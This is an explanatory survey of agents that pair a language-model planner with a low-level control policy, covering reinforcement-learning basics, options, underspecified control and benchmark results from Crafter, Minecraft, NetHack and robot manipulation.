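# Language models as planners for reinforcement-learning agents, and the problem of unspecified low-level control

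## What does it mean to plan with a language model and act with a learned policy?

Some artificial agents split their work between a planner and a low-level policy. The planner is a language model, trained on large amounts of text, that chooses what the agent should try to achieve next, such as collecting wood or opening a drawer. This aim is called a subgoal. The low-level policy is a smaller, faster network, trained in the particular game or on the particular robot, that turns each subgoal into primitive actions. A primitive action is the smallest command the environment accepts, such as one key press or one motor target.

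The language model and the learned policy each make up for a weakness in the other. Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* that models with broad training on text and images produce good high-level plans but struggle to turn them into fast, reliable actions in unfamiliar environments. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning act quickly and smoothly but are hard to steer with open-ended instructions.

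### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. In the standard formulation, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out, time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent perceives the state of the environment, s_t, and chooses a primitive action, a_t. One step later the environment returns a reward, r_{t+1}, and a new state, s_{t+1}. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

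V^π(s) = E[ r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + … | s_t = s ]

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps ahead adds less than 0.01 to the present value. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise these values. In most games and on most robots, it observes only part of the state, for example one camera image, and has to choose its actions based on that.

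### Crafting a tool by trial and error

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player has 17 primitive actions, including four moves, a "do" action that interacts with whatever is in front of the player, and a separate action for making each tool. To make an iron pickaxe, the player must be near a table and a furnace and have wood, coal and iron in the inventory. Building the furnace requires stone, mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, and making a wood pickaxe requires wood and a nearby table, which is also built from wood. An action has no effect if its requirements are unmet, so an agent that tries to make an iron pickaxe at the start of the game gets no hint of what was missing.

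Crafter gives a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that the player unlocks each of 22 achievements, and adds or subtracts 0.1 for each health point regained or lost. An episode can last 10,000 steps, so almost no steps earn a reward for progress. Such sparse rewards make learning hard because the agent has to stumble on the rewarded event before it can learn anything from it, and then has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the reward.

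Hafner measured how often different players completed each step of the chain. PPO, a widely used algorithm, adjusts the policy directly. DreamerV2 learns a model of the game and improves its policy inside that model.

| Step | Random actions | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 83.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Place table | 4.4% | 66.1% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3% | 21.1% | 59.6% | 100% |
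| Collect stone | 0.0% | 3.0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Place furnace | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 32% |
| Collect iron | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 53% |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26% |
| Collect diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12% |

The table understates the two learning agents' final skill because their rates cover all one million steps of practice, including the clumsy early episodes. The human experts had the game's instructions and several hours to practise. Even so, in every column, each stage reduces the number of episodes in which the agent can attempt the next one. Crafter also rewards the intermediate steps, and if it had rewarded only the diamond, these learning agents would have had practically nothing to learn from.

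More practice overcomes much of this. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster. A plain PPO agent then reached about 90% of the maximum return after one billion steps, which took 51 minutes on a single graphics processor. At five steps per second, a person would need more than six years of continuous play to take that many steps. Long tasks with sparse reward can therefore be learned, but they take a lot of practice, which matters most where steps are slow, as on a physical robot, or where the chain is longer. On Craftax, the harder game they built on top of Crafter, agents given one billion steps mastered most of the basic achievements but made no progress on the hardest ones, and ten billion steps barely helped.

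### Options and goal-conditioned policies

Hierarchical reinforcement learning addresses the problem by letting the agent decide in larger units than single actions. The usual formal unit is the option, which Sutton and colleagues define as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π is the policy that chooses primitive actions while the option runs.
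- β(s), the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops on reaching state s.

Their example is an option for opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among both options and primitive actions. It picks one, follows it until it ends, and picks again. The theory also allows an option to stop after a set time, in which case its termination condition must depend on how long it has been running as well as on the present state.

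A reusable behaviour of this kind is often called a skill, whether a network has learned it or a programmer has written it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) explains how good skills help an agent. The agent can explore through coherent stretches of behaviour instead of jittering from one action to the next, assign credit to a handful of large decisions instead of thousands of small ones, and reuse skills in new tasks. However, a fixed set of skills may exclude the best possible policy, which primitive actions can always express. In the paper's example, a rigid door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, while a more flexible policy might succeed.

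A separate policy for every skill becomes unwieldy when the agent might need hundreds of skills. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an additional input, so one network can pursue many goals. Its reward during training also depends on the goal. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses sentences as goals, with a function Ψ(s, g) that returns 1 if the sentence g is true of state s and 0 otherwise. Many different states can satisfy the same goal; for example, "red ball in front of blue cube" is true of countless arrangements of a table.

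With g held fixed, a goal-conditioned policy serves as the policy of an option, but the option still needs a termination condition. In a two-level agent, this is the completion test, a rule or model that determines whether the agent has reached the subgoal.

### The two-level loop

Most of the systems that combine a planner with a low-level policy run some version of the following loop.

1. The planner receives the task and a description or image of the present situation, and emits a subgoal g.
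2. The low-level policy chooses a primitive action from π(a | s, g), and the environment moves to a new state.
3. The completion test checks the new state against g. If the agent has not reached the subgoal, step 2 repeats with the same g.
4. When the test fires, control returns to the planner, which emits the next subgoal.

To make the pickaxe, the planner might first emit "collect wood". The low-level policy then moves the agent to a tree and gathers wood, perhaps over several dozen actions, until the inventory holds enough. The planner next emits "place a table", and so on. Each tool takes a few decisions by the planner and hundreds by the low-level policy.

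Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, write the loop out as an algorithm with two additions that most practical systems need in some form. First, the planner produces a list of subgoals at the start, and a pointer moves down the list each time the completion test passes. Second, the planner revises the rest of the list at regular intervals, and whenever the agent has spent a fixed number of steps on one subgoal without reaching it. Without such a limit, the agent would stay on an unreachable subgoal forever. Hounwanou and colleagues say the completion test can use signals from the game, a small trained classifier, or a query to the language model.

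In Instruct-to-Act, a system by Tang and colleagues, the low-level policy estimates when each instruction is complete. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes a short instruction. The controller receives the instruction and the image stream, and at every step outputs both an action and a probability that it has completed the instruction. When that probability is high, the planner issues the next instruction. Tang and colleagues trained one controller for each of seven environments without changing the planners' weights. On average, the controllers correctly followed 92.8% of the instructions they received from several planners. On every task, GPT-4o did better when it gave occasional instructions to a trained controller than when it chose the low-level actions itself. This supports separating planning from control, but GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, so the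 comparison doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 would act without a trained controller.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the planner, which is formally the policy over options. The model chooses from skills written as code, primitive actions, or both, and waits for its choice to finish. A skill stops when it succeeds, but also when something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health, so that the planner can reconsider.

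### What a frozen language model contributes

A frozen model is a pretrained model whose weights stay unchanged for the task. It is useful as a planner because it already has knowledge that a reinforcement-learning agent would otherwise have to discover. People have written a great deal about Minecraft recipes, kitchens and the usual order of household chores, and a model trained on that text can reproduce much of it. The knowledge can also come from the prompt. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SPRING, a system that gave a language model Hafner's paper on Crafter and had it choose actions by working through a fixed set of questions. If the planner already has the rule "stone needs a wood pickaxe", the agent doesn't have to spend thousands of episodes trying to mine stone with bare hands. Freezing the model also lets developers exchange one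 planner for another without retraining the controller.

Language models' knowledge of how to do tasks has gaps. Hounwanou and colleagues asked a fairly small model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, to plan 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid worlds. Every answer contained a readable plan, but the plans covered only 54.8% of the subgoals that the researchers had written by hand, and included on average 5.3 subgoals that matched none of them. The grading relied on shared words, so it probably penalised some sound plans for their phrasing. A larger limit is that plans leave out the details of low-level control. A language model asked to fetch a mug from the kitchen and rinse it if dirty lists sensible steps, but not how many primitive actions it takes to cross the hallway or how to recover from a failed grasp. Many different sequences of primitive actions fit the same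 plan, a condition known as underspecified control.

Planning is one of several jobs that researchers give to language models in reinforcement learning, and the same model can do more than one of them. A language model can also write the rewards used to train the low-level policy. In Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems that Hounwanou and colleagues discuss, it writes a program that scores the agent's behaviour at every step, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on those scores. The language model need not be kept after training. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related system, ELLM, which puts what the agent has just done into words and bases the reward on how closely that description matches the language model's plan.

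As a code writer, the model writes a program that controls the agent directly. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists Code as Policies, in which a language model writes executable control programs for robots, among the works that established this use. The program takes the place of a learned low-level policy. A planner, by contrast, keeps giving instructions while the agent acts and depends on another component to carry them out.

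### From feudal managers to frozen planners

The two-level idea is much older than language models. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy of learning modules, called managers and sub-managers, to find a goal in a maze. Each manager covered a region of the maze and could order the level below to move the agent north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the region. Under "reward hiding", a sub-manager earned its reward for carrying out the order, even if the order was a mistake. Under "information hiding", a manager received information about the maze only at the level of detail at which it made decisions. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the system learned more slowly than an ordinary, single-level learner at first and much faster later, although Dayan and Hinton had done little to tune either method and advised reading the comparison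 with care.

Reward hiding is the principle that matters most for later work. It lets the lower level become competent before the upper level has learned to produce good instructions. It also lets researchers train the two levels separately, which makes it possible to use a ready-made language model as the upper level.

The options framework of 1999 provided a common mathematics for extended actions, but left open what the levels of a hierarchy should pass to each other. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues used language for this. They trained a low-level policy to follow written instructions about pushing coloured objects around a simulated table. They then trained a high-level policy to choose from 80 such instructions, with five low-level steps for each, and rewarded it only when the whole arrangement was right. The two-level agent solved all three of the main tasks, while a single-level learner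 solved two and two earlier hierarchical methods learned no reasonable policy for any of them. The high-level policy still had to learn by trial and error which instruction to give when, and the instructions were specific to that tabletop environment.

Starting in 2022, researchers replaced the learned upper level with a frozen language model, so the upper level no longer needed to learn from reward. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) describes an early example in which Huang and colleagues prompted such a model to translate household goals into actions from a fixed vocabulary. SayCan, also from 2022, used the language model to choose among existing robot policies.

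### The test worlds

Minecraft is one of a few environments that recur throughout this research. It is a three-dimensional game with randomly generated terrain that the player can dig up and rebuild, and a long progression of tools and materials in which later items depend on earlier ones. Researchers often test agents on obtaining a diamond. Some agents play with keyboard and mouse commands, while others use ready-made actions from a programming library.

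Crafter reduces the same kind of game to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the agent sees a small window around the player. Craftax extends it to nine floors with 43 primitive actions and 65 achievements, and adds potions, spells and dungeon monsters from NetHack. NetHack is a turn-based dungeon game known to be hard for people. The player descends through about fifty randomly generated levels to retrieve an amulet, then must bring it back to the surface. Successful games last tens to hundreds of thousands of turns, and as Cupiał and colleagues point out, one mistake can end a run.

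In simulated robot manipulation, an arm picks up, places, opens or assembles objects inside a physics simulator. The primitive actions are continuous, such as gripper positions or joint torques, whereas the games offer a short list of commands. LIBERO and SimplerEnv are common benchmarks, with tasks such as placing an item or operating a drawer, and RoboDojo is a more recent set of 42 tasks. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026) warn in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* that success in simulation often correlates poorly with success on real robots, because simulators miss details of lighting, surfaces and joint stiffness.

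## Why does a correct plan leave the agent's actions open?

A plan lists results for the low-level policy to achieve, and the completion tests check only for those results. Usually many policies would pass every test. Some are quick and safe, while others lead the agent to waste supplies, lose health or knock something over on the way. A correct plan can give the agent no basis for choosing among them.

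### The set of policies that fit a plan

Write the plan as a list of subgoals, P = (g₁, …, gₙ), each with its completion test. Let Π(P) be the set of low-level policies that pass all n tests in order, and let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average over the whole task. Control is underspecified when Π(P) contains more than one way of acting. The spread of returns within the set measures how much this matters:

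Δ(P) = max J(π) − min J(π), over all π in Π(P)

If the spread is zero, any policy in the set will do, but if it is large, the agent needs something besides the plan to choose a good one.

In an invented example, an agent on a grid is told to "go to the target", which lies 3 cells east and 2 north. The agent moves one cell at a time, so a shortest path has five moves, two of them north, and there are 10 such paths. All 10 fit the instruction equally well. A hostile creature stands 1 cell east and 1 north of the start. There are 2 ways to reach that cell and 3 ways to go on from it to the target, so 6 of the 10 paths run into the creature. The agent earns 10 points for arriving and loses 5 on contact, so the 4 safe paths return 10 points and the other 6 return 5. A shortest path drawn at random returns 7 points on average.

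Adding "keep away from the creature" to the plan leaves 4 shortest paths, all worth 10 points, so the agent still has a choice of moves, but the choice no longer affects the score. A good plan doesn't have to specify every key press, as long as it rules out the ones that lower the score.

An agent's return can also depend on where it completes a subgoal. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes a robot that has to leave a room and reach a goal in the next one, losing 1 point per move. The subtask "Exit" ends at either of two doors. The robot loses 2 more points on the way to the goal if it leaves by the upper door, and 6 more if it leaves by the lower one. A policy trained only to get out quickly takes the nearest door, which in part of the room is the lower one. Dietterich calls the result recursively optimal, because each subtask's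 policy is the best one for that subtask alone, but not hierarchically optimal, because a different policy could earn more reward with the same subtasks. Ending the subtask with a reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would fix the problem, but the programmer would have to know those values in advance.

### Telling it apart from other failures

Perfect control can't make up for a wrong plan. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, had a language model estimate the materials needed to obtain a diamond in the fast version of Crafter. It estimated 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough, so even a flawless low-level policy would have gathered about twice as much as it needed. A plan can also lack a step. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), agents solved none of the 105 episodes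 with a switch-operated gate. In 38 of them, the agent stood on the working switch, one action away from opening the gate, but did not connect the two.

A plan P is infeasible when Π(P) is empty. In Crafter, a plan to mine stone with bare hands is infeasible because no sequence of primitive actions can do it, so better control would not make the plan work.

An agent that cannot see has a different problem, because it lacks the information to follow any of the good policies in the set. *AtariBench* (2026) includes a case from Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the direction of the ball. An agent that makes this mistake can move the paddle to the wrong side even if it knows the controls.

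These failures are easy to confuse from the outside. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra move a simulated two-armed robot and counted how often a gripper closed on nothing. Over 42 episodes, the count fell from 41 to 16 when the model also received depth images, which show how far away things are. Many of the misses that looked like poor control came from a lack of information about the scene.

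A model can also form the right intention but fail to carry it out. In an example from *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it should move down to a door and leave the room, then kept pressing "down" without lining itself up with the door. It had earlier noted that the door was to the bottom left, so a failure to see where the door was does not explain the mistake. *GameWorld* (2026) has a separate category for failures in which the intention is right but the action is mistimed or imprecise.

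### What a plan in words leaves out

The most basic omission is which controls to use, since an instruction like "jump" does not identify a key. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of video games, prompts the model to extract the key for each action from the game's instructions. If the game lists no controls, the model has to infer them, and the prompt includes a hint that platform games usually use the arrow keys or WASD and the space bar.

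A plan may also leave open which object it refers to and where that object is. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how this affects a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network trained to map images and an instruction to robot actions. They ran the VLA π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks, ten times for each wording. It succeeded 38.0% of the time when the instruction named every action, object and destination. Success fell by only 2.8 points when the instruction identified things by their place or appearance, as in "the bin on the left", but by 11.1 points when it omitted the reference and by 15.2 when it gave only a purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour.

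Geometry and force are harder to put into an instruction. Dai, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *Language Movement Primitives*, use a standard equation for robot motion that separates the destination from the path:

T²ξ″ = α(β(g − ξ) − Tξ′) + f

Here ξ is the position of the robot's hand along one axis, ξ′ its velocity and ξ″ its acceleration. T sets the duration, and α and β are positive constants. The first term on the right pulls the hand towards the goal g like a damped spring. The second term, f, shapes the path and fades out near the end, so the hand reaches g whichever path it takes. The instruction "Move the sponge to the plate" specifies g but not f, though f may determine whether the sponge passes over a glass or hits it.

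When an action involves physical contact, a plan can also leave open how far and how hard to press. *ROSWORLD* (2026) tests models that use a computer by moving a robot body to press the computer's keys. For every model, the most common failure was an intended key press that didn't register, which happened in 27–32% of attempts by GPT models and 40–70% of attempts by the others. In one case, the robot pressed Ctrl+Y instead of Ctrl+U because of the position of its right hand.

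Timing can make a simple subgoal almost impossible to reach by chance. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that a Minecraft player who is already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get one log, which means holding a button down for three seconds at 20 actions per second. An agent that attacked with probability 1/2 at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The subgoal "collect wood" doesn't specify how many attacks are needed or that they must be consecutive.

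The agent also needs to know when to stop. Some models in *VisGym* (2026) ended episodes before reaching the goal. *ROSWORLD* recorded 15 runs in which a model wrongly declared success, and in 6 of the 10 sampled, the model had made the change on screen but never saved or exported it. A bad stopping rule can do more damage than stopping early, because it can trap the agent in a loop. In Dietterich's example, suppose the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, the robot then heads for the nearest door, returns to the first room, and repeats the cycle forever.

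Finally, an instruction seldom lists the conditions to preserve along the way, such as health, supplies or objects that should not be moved. In an example from Zabounidis and colleagues, an agent told to collect iron can rush to the ore and end up with the iron, little health and a hostile creature beside it. The agent passes the completion test but starts the next subgoal in a terrible position. Training each skill only on its own test encourages this, because the skill is not penalized for what happens afterwards. Robots have the same problem. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. Paths with the same start and end can pass at different distances from a person, a laptop and the table, so a language model compares the user's demonstration with the shortest path to infer which distances matter to the user.

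Writing longer instructions solves only part of this. π0.5 still failed 62% of the time with Xu and Wu's fully explicit wording. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) varied the instruction for moving an apple to a pan and found that the same VLA did worse with either too much detail or too little. The test covered only one task, with the apple in a fixed position, but the result suggests that a low-level policy can use only the kinds of detail it has learned to act on.

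### Does training on text explain the gap?

The people who build these systems often trace the gap to how language models learn. Dai and colleagues describe a robot that knows what to do but not how to do it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Text seldom records motor signals, such as the timing of key presses or the torque at a joint.
2. Controls differ between games and between robot bodies, so signals recorded for one would often be wrong for another.
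3. Skilled movement depends on feedback, so a fixed list of commands would not be enough anyway.

If all three hold, a model can learn from reading what should happen next without learning which primitive actions would make it happen.

When people write instructions, they leave out far more than motor signals. Xu and Wu showed 50 participants videos of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. As tasks grew from one step to three or more, instructions lengthened only from 9.1 to 15.8 words, and the share of actions, objects and destinations that people named directly fell from 89% to 27%. Some movements are also hard to describe at all. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) gives the example of a dance routine.

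Video comes closer than text to recording control, but it usually lacks the key presses too. Baker and colleagues collected about 70,000 hours of usable Minecraft video from the web, with no record of what the players had pressed. They then paid people to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. A model trained on 1,962 hours of this play used the frames before and after each moment to predict the key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They used its predictions as labels for the web videos and trained a policy that could chop down trees and sometimes build a crafting table. It made 0.19 tables per hour, against 5.44 for the paid players. A modest amount of labelled play was therefore enough to recover most of the missing motor signals, so their absence from the web is a much smaller obstacle to learning control from video than from text.

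The second premise is true but easy to overstate. Luo and colleagues note that a new game can change what an action means, as well as the objective and the look of the screen. But controls follow conventions that people write down, as the arrow-key hint in *PlaySuite* shows. Software can also hide differences between bodies. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose a position for the gripper and left the joint movements to ordinary planning software, which involves no learning.

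Research on human movement provides good support for the third premise. According to optimal feedback control, a leading theory in that field, a good controller corrects an error only when the error threatens the goal. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* gives the example of a person steering a boat, who should correct for a gust of wind more vigorously in a narrow channel than on the open sea. A list of rudder positions written beforehand could not respond to gusts this way. Still, some features of skilled movement don't require feedback. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* simulates an arm pointing at a line. People's errors in such tasks are larger in directions that don't matter, and the simulated arm reproduced this pattern without sensing anything during the movement, by tensing opposing muscles to stiffen itself.

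A language model also gets feedback if it receives a new image after each short motion and answers before the scene changes. The need for feedback therefore doesn't show that a learned low-level policy must handle it. When Wang and colleagues cut off each of the robot's motions after about 0.8 seconds to give GPT-6 Astra a new image, the model's score rose from 34.7 to 38.0 out of 100.

Recent models weaken the conclusion because they produce usable numerical actions. GPT-6 Astra, with no training for the robot, outscored all 40 public policies on the RoboDojo benchmark. However, it completed only 22.48% of trials, and Zhang and colleagues found errors in lift height, approach angle and timing even where it seemed to understand the task. Dai and colleagues built a system in which a vision-language model sets the numbers that shape f in the equation above. The system completed 54% of 31 real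 tabletop tasks without corrections from a person, against 35% for the best alternative they tested. The argument from pretraining now supports only the weaker claim that reading about a task does not guarantee the ability to carry it out, so a given model's ability has to be measured.

Even when the model is good at acting, a correct plan can leave the agent's actions open because the plan doesn't specify them. "Go to the target" fits ten paths whether a trained policy or the language model itself picks the moves, and either one needs a standard for choosing among them. People seem to have such a standard. *Embodied sensorimotor control* explains that there are infinitely many ways to reach for a cup of coffee, yet people's movements are remarkably alike. Researchers account for this with a cost function that penalises factors such as effort and jerkiness. In reinforcement learning, the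 reward can provide the standard, which is one reason to train the low-level policy in its environment.

### Ready-made and learned skills in Minecraft

An experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LARM*, gives some idea of how much the layer below the planner can matter. They trained a small vision-language model, with about 3 billion parameters, to choose the next skill in Minecraft, such as chopping down a tree. During training, GPT-4 judged whether each choice was correct and whether it had helped, and the small model was rewarded accordingly. The skills were carried out by policies trained with reinforcement learning in one setting, MineDojo, and by ready-made functions from a programming library in the other, Mineflayer. The agent made 30 attempts at each item.

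| Item | Learned skills (MineDojo) | Ready-made functions (Mineflayer) |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden sword | 70% | 100% |
| Stone sword | 40% | 100% |
| Iron sword | 27% | 100% |
| Diamond sword | not reported | 93% |
| Enchanted diamond sword | not reported | 53% |

The agent made an iron sword every time when it used ready-made functions, but failed almost three times in four when it used learned skills. Bad planning probably explains little of the difference, because the order of the steps is common knowledge among Minecraft players and much the same in both settings. A more likely cause is that the failures of unreliable skills compound. If each of ten skills works 90% of the time and the agent gets one try at each, it completes all ten about 35% of the time.

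The comparison is not controlled, and Li and colleagues report the two settings separately. Agents in MineDojo start with some tools, while agents in Mineflayer usually start with none, which should have favoured the learned skills. But the Mineflayer functions include one that finds the nearest stone, so some of their advantage may come from easier searching rather than better movement.

In LARM's tables, the model chooses among skills in both settings and never presses a key, so the experiment doesn't compare high-level commands with raw key presses either. It is sometimes described that way. Zabounidis and colleagues summarise it as showing that language models restricted to low-level motor control achieve 70% on basic items and fail entirely at complex ones, but with learned skills the model still obtained an iron ingot in 60% of attempts and an iron sword in 27%. To isolate the effect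 of the commands, an experiment has to keep the game and the planner fixed and change only the commands the planner can give, as Cupiał and colleagues did in NetHack with skills and primitive actions.

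## How much control does the action interface supply?

An agent's action interface is the set of commands that its planner may issue. Some interfaces accept only native controls, the key presses and mouse movements a person would use. Others accept semantic commands, such as "mine three iron ore" or "go to these coordinates", which prewritten software translates into key presses. Luo and colleagues point out that a planner using semantic commands and a policy using a keyboard and mouse receive different support. Many well-known successes of language models in games and robotics relied on semantic commands, and part of the credit belongs to the software that carried them out.

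### Programs that call ready-made motions

*Code as Policies* (2022), an early example from robotics, gives a language model a few requests, each followed by matching code, and the model then writes a short program for a new request. The program processes the output of perception software, such as an object detector, and calls ready-made control functions with suitable numbers. Last Week in AI's *Robots That Write Their Own Code* gives an example with two ready-made functions. One returns an object's position when given its name, and the other runs a scripted pick-and-place motion. A program that moves a block into a bowl only needs to name the two objects and pass their positions to the motion function, because the supplied functions find the objects in the image and move the arm.

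Some of the programs contain feedback loops as well as sequences of motions, and the robots in *Code as Policies* also ran controllers that regulate how the arm responds to contact. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes this approach from choosing among a fixed set of skills, because a program can combine branches, loops and function calls into a behaviour that was not predefined. But the program depends on the low-level functions it calls. According to Google Research's post, it is limited by what the perception functions can describe (few could tell whether a path was "bumpy") and by which motions are available, with only a handful of adjustable settings. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still calls physical grounding the central bottleneck, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot's motion is continuous and depends on contact and calibration.

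### What one Voyager call does

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to Minecraft. Its agent plays through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft characters. GPT-4 proposes a task, writes a program for it, and revises the program using error messages and reports from the game. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the agent saves the program for later use. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another task.

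GPT-4 did not have to start from Mineflayer's basic functions. Wang and colleagues wrote a set of helpers, and the prompt told GPT-4 to use them in place of lower-level calls such as the one for digging. To get a piece of oak, the program calls `mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 1)`, which sets off the following steps:

1. The helper searches the game's data for a block of that name within 32 blocks of the player.
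2. It passes the block to a plugin, *mineflayer-collectblock*, which gets the player to the block, selects the best tool for it, mines it and picks up what drops.
3. For the walk, a second plugin, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, runs A*, a standard algorithm for finding the cheapest route. By default, the route may include digging through obstacles, placing blocks to climb on and jumping over gaps, but no drop of more than four blocks onto land. The plugin recalculates the route when the surroundings change.
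4. The pathfinder checks for itself whether the player has arrived, and returns an error if something goes wrong.

This single call carries out all 60 consecutive attack steps that one log requires, and it works much like an option. Other helpers handle as much low-level control. `killMob` fights a creature and walks to collect what it drops, and `craftItem` finds a nearby crafting table, walks to it and looks up the recipe. The player also keeps its inventory when it dies.

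With this support, Voyager collected 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, and made a diamond tool in one of three runs. The commands explain only part of this result. Wang and colleagues adapted two earlier agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, to the same setting, and neither made even a wooden tool in three runs. GPT-4 also obtained 5.7 times as many different items as GPT-3.5 when each wrote the programs. Even when the commands handled movement, the models of 2023 still found it hard to choose the right calls in the right order. Wang and colleagues left out agents that play from screen images with low-level controls, saying the comparison would not be like for like. They described their focus as lifelong learning with GPT-4, not 3D perception or movement.

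### The Ender Dragon run

Three years later, a team of language-model agents finished the game using the same library. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents entered a randomly generated world with the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. A player must get blaze rods and ender pearls from an underworld called the Nether, find an underground stronghold, and then destroy ten crystals that keep healing the dragon. The agents defeated the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes, with 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. At list prices, the model calls up to that point cost about $520.

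Each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, waited while its character ran it, read the text that came back and wrote the next one. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. The agents had to do more of the planning and control themselves than GPT-4 did in Voyager. They had Mineflayer and its pathfinding plugin, but no ready-made `mineBlock` or `killMob`, no list of tasks and no advice on strategy. They built 42 helper functions, including small controllers that ran in the background. They also had to recover the items they dropped when they died, whereas Voyager's player kept its inventory.

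The library still gave the agents information that no human player has. Mineflayer reports exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks behind solid rock, and the agents could read the dragon's internal state down to the number of its current behaviour phase. The library also supplied the precise measurements for a method one agent devised to find the stronghold. In Minecraft, a thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. The agent threw two eyes from different places, had its program read each eye's coordinates every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines of flight crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room, which lay about 1.3 kilometres from the team's village.

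Although the agents had good commands, the dragon killed them 69 times, and the fight in its home dimension took nearly 14 hours. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that the crystals were restoring the dragon's health and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt beside the pillars that held them. Destroying all ten took another four hours and forty minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later. The agents eventually corrected this failure of planning, which better motor control alone would not have fixed.

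The run is strong evidence that general-purpose coding agents can pursue a goal for more than a day and turn what they know about Minecraft into working programs. It is weak evidence about native control, playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse, which Faldor and colleagues say remains much harder. The run was also on Easy difficulty, and it is the only one they report, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would succeed.

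### NetHack with the commands changed and the rest held fixed

Neither Minecraft project shows how much the commands contributed, because neither tested the same agent with lower-level ones. Cupiał and colleagues made that comparison in NetHack. They wrote CodeHack, a library of Python skills such as "explore", "fight_melee" and "pickup_armor", and gave language models primitive actions only, 78 skills only, or both. Only the list of available commands changed between these interfaces, while the game settings, observation format and prompt template stayed the same.

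The interfaces differ in more than the number of steps they require. To throw a weapon with primitive actions, the model must issue the throw command, then the item's inventory letter, then a direction. A skill such as "goto_room" plans a route over a map the software has stored and carries out all the moves.

Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families without training them on the game. They ran 64 episodes per model and interface, but only 32 for GPT-5 because of its cost. Their main measure, progression, uses records of human games to estimate the chance that a human player who had reached the same dungeon level or experience level would win. It runs from 0% at the start to 100% for a finished game.

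| Average over 14 models | Primitives only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Game score | 84 | 318 | 291 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Tokens per episode | 6.7 million | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |
| Cost per episode | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

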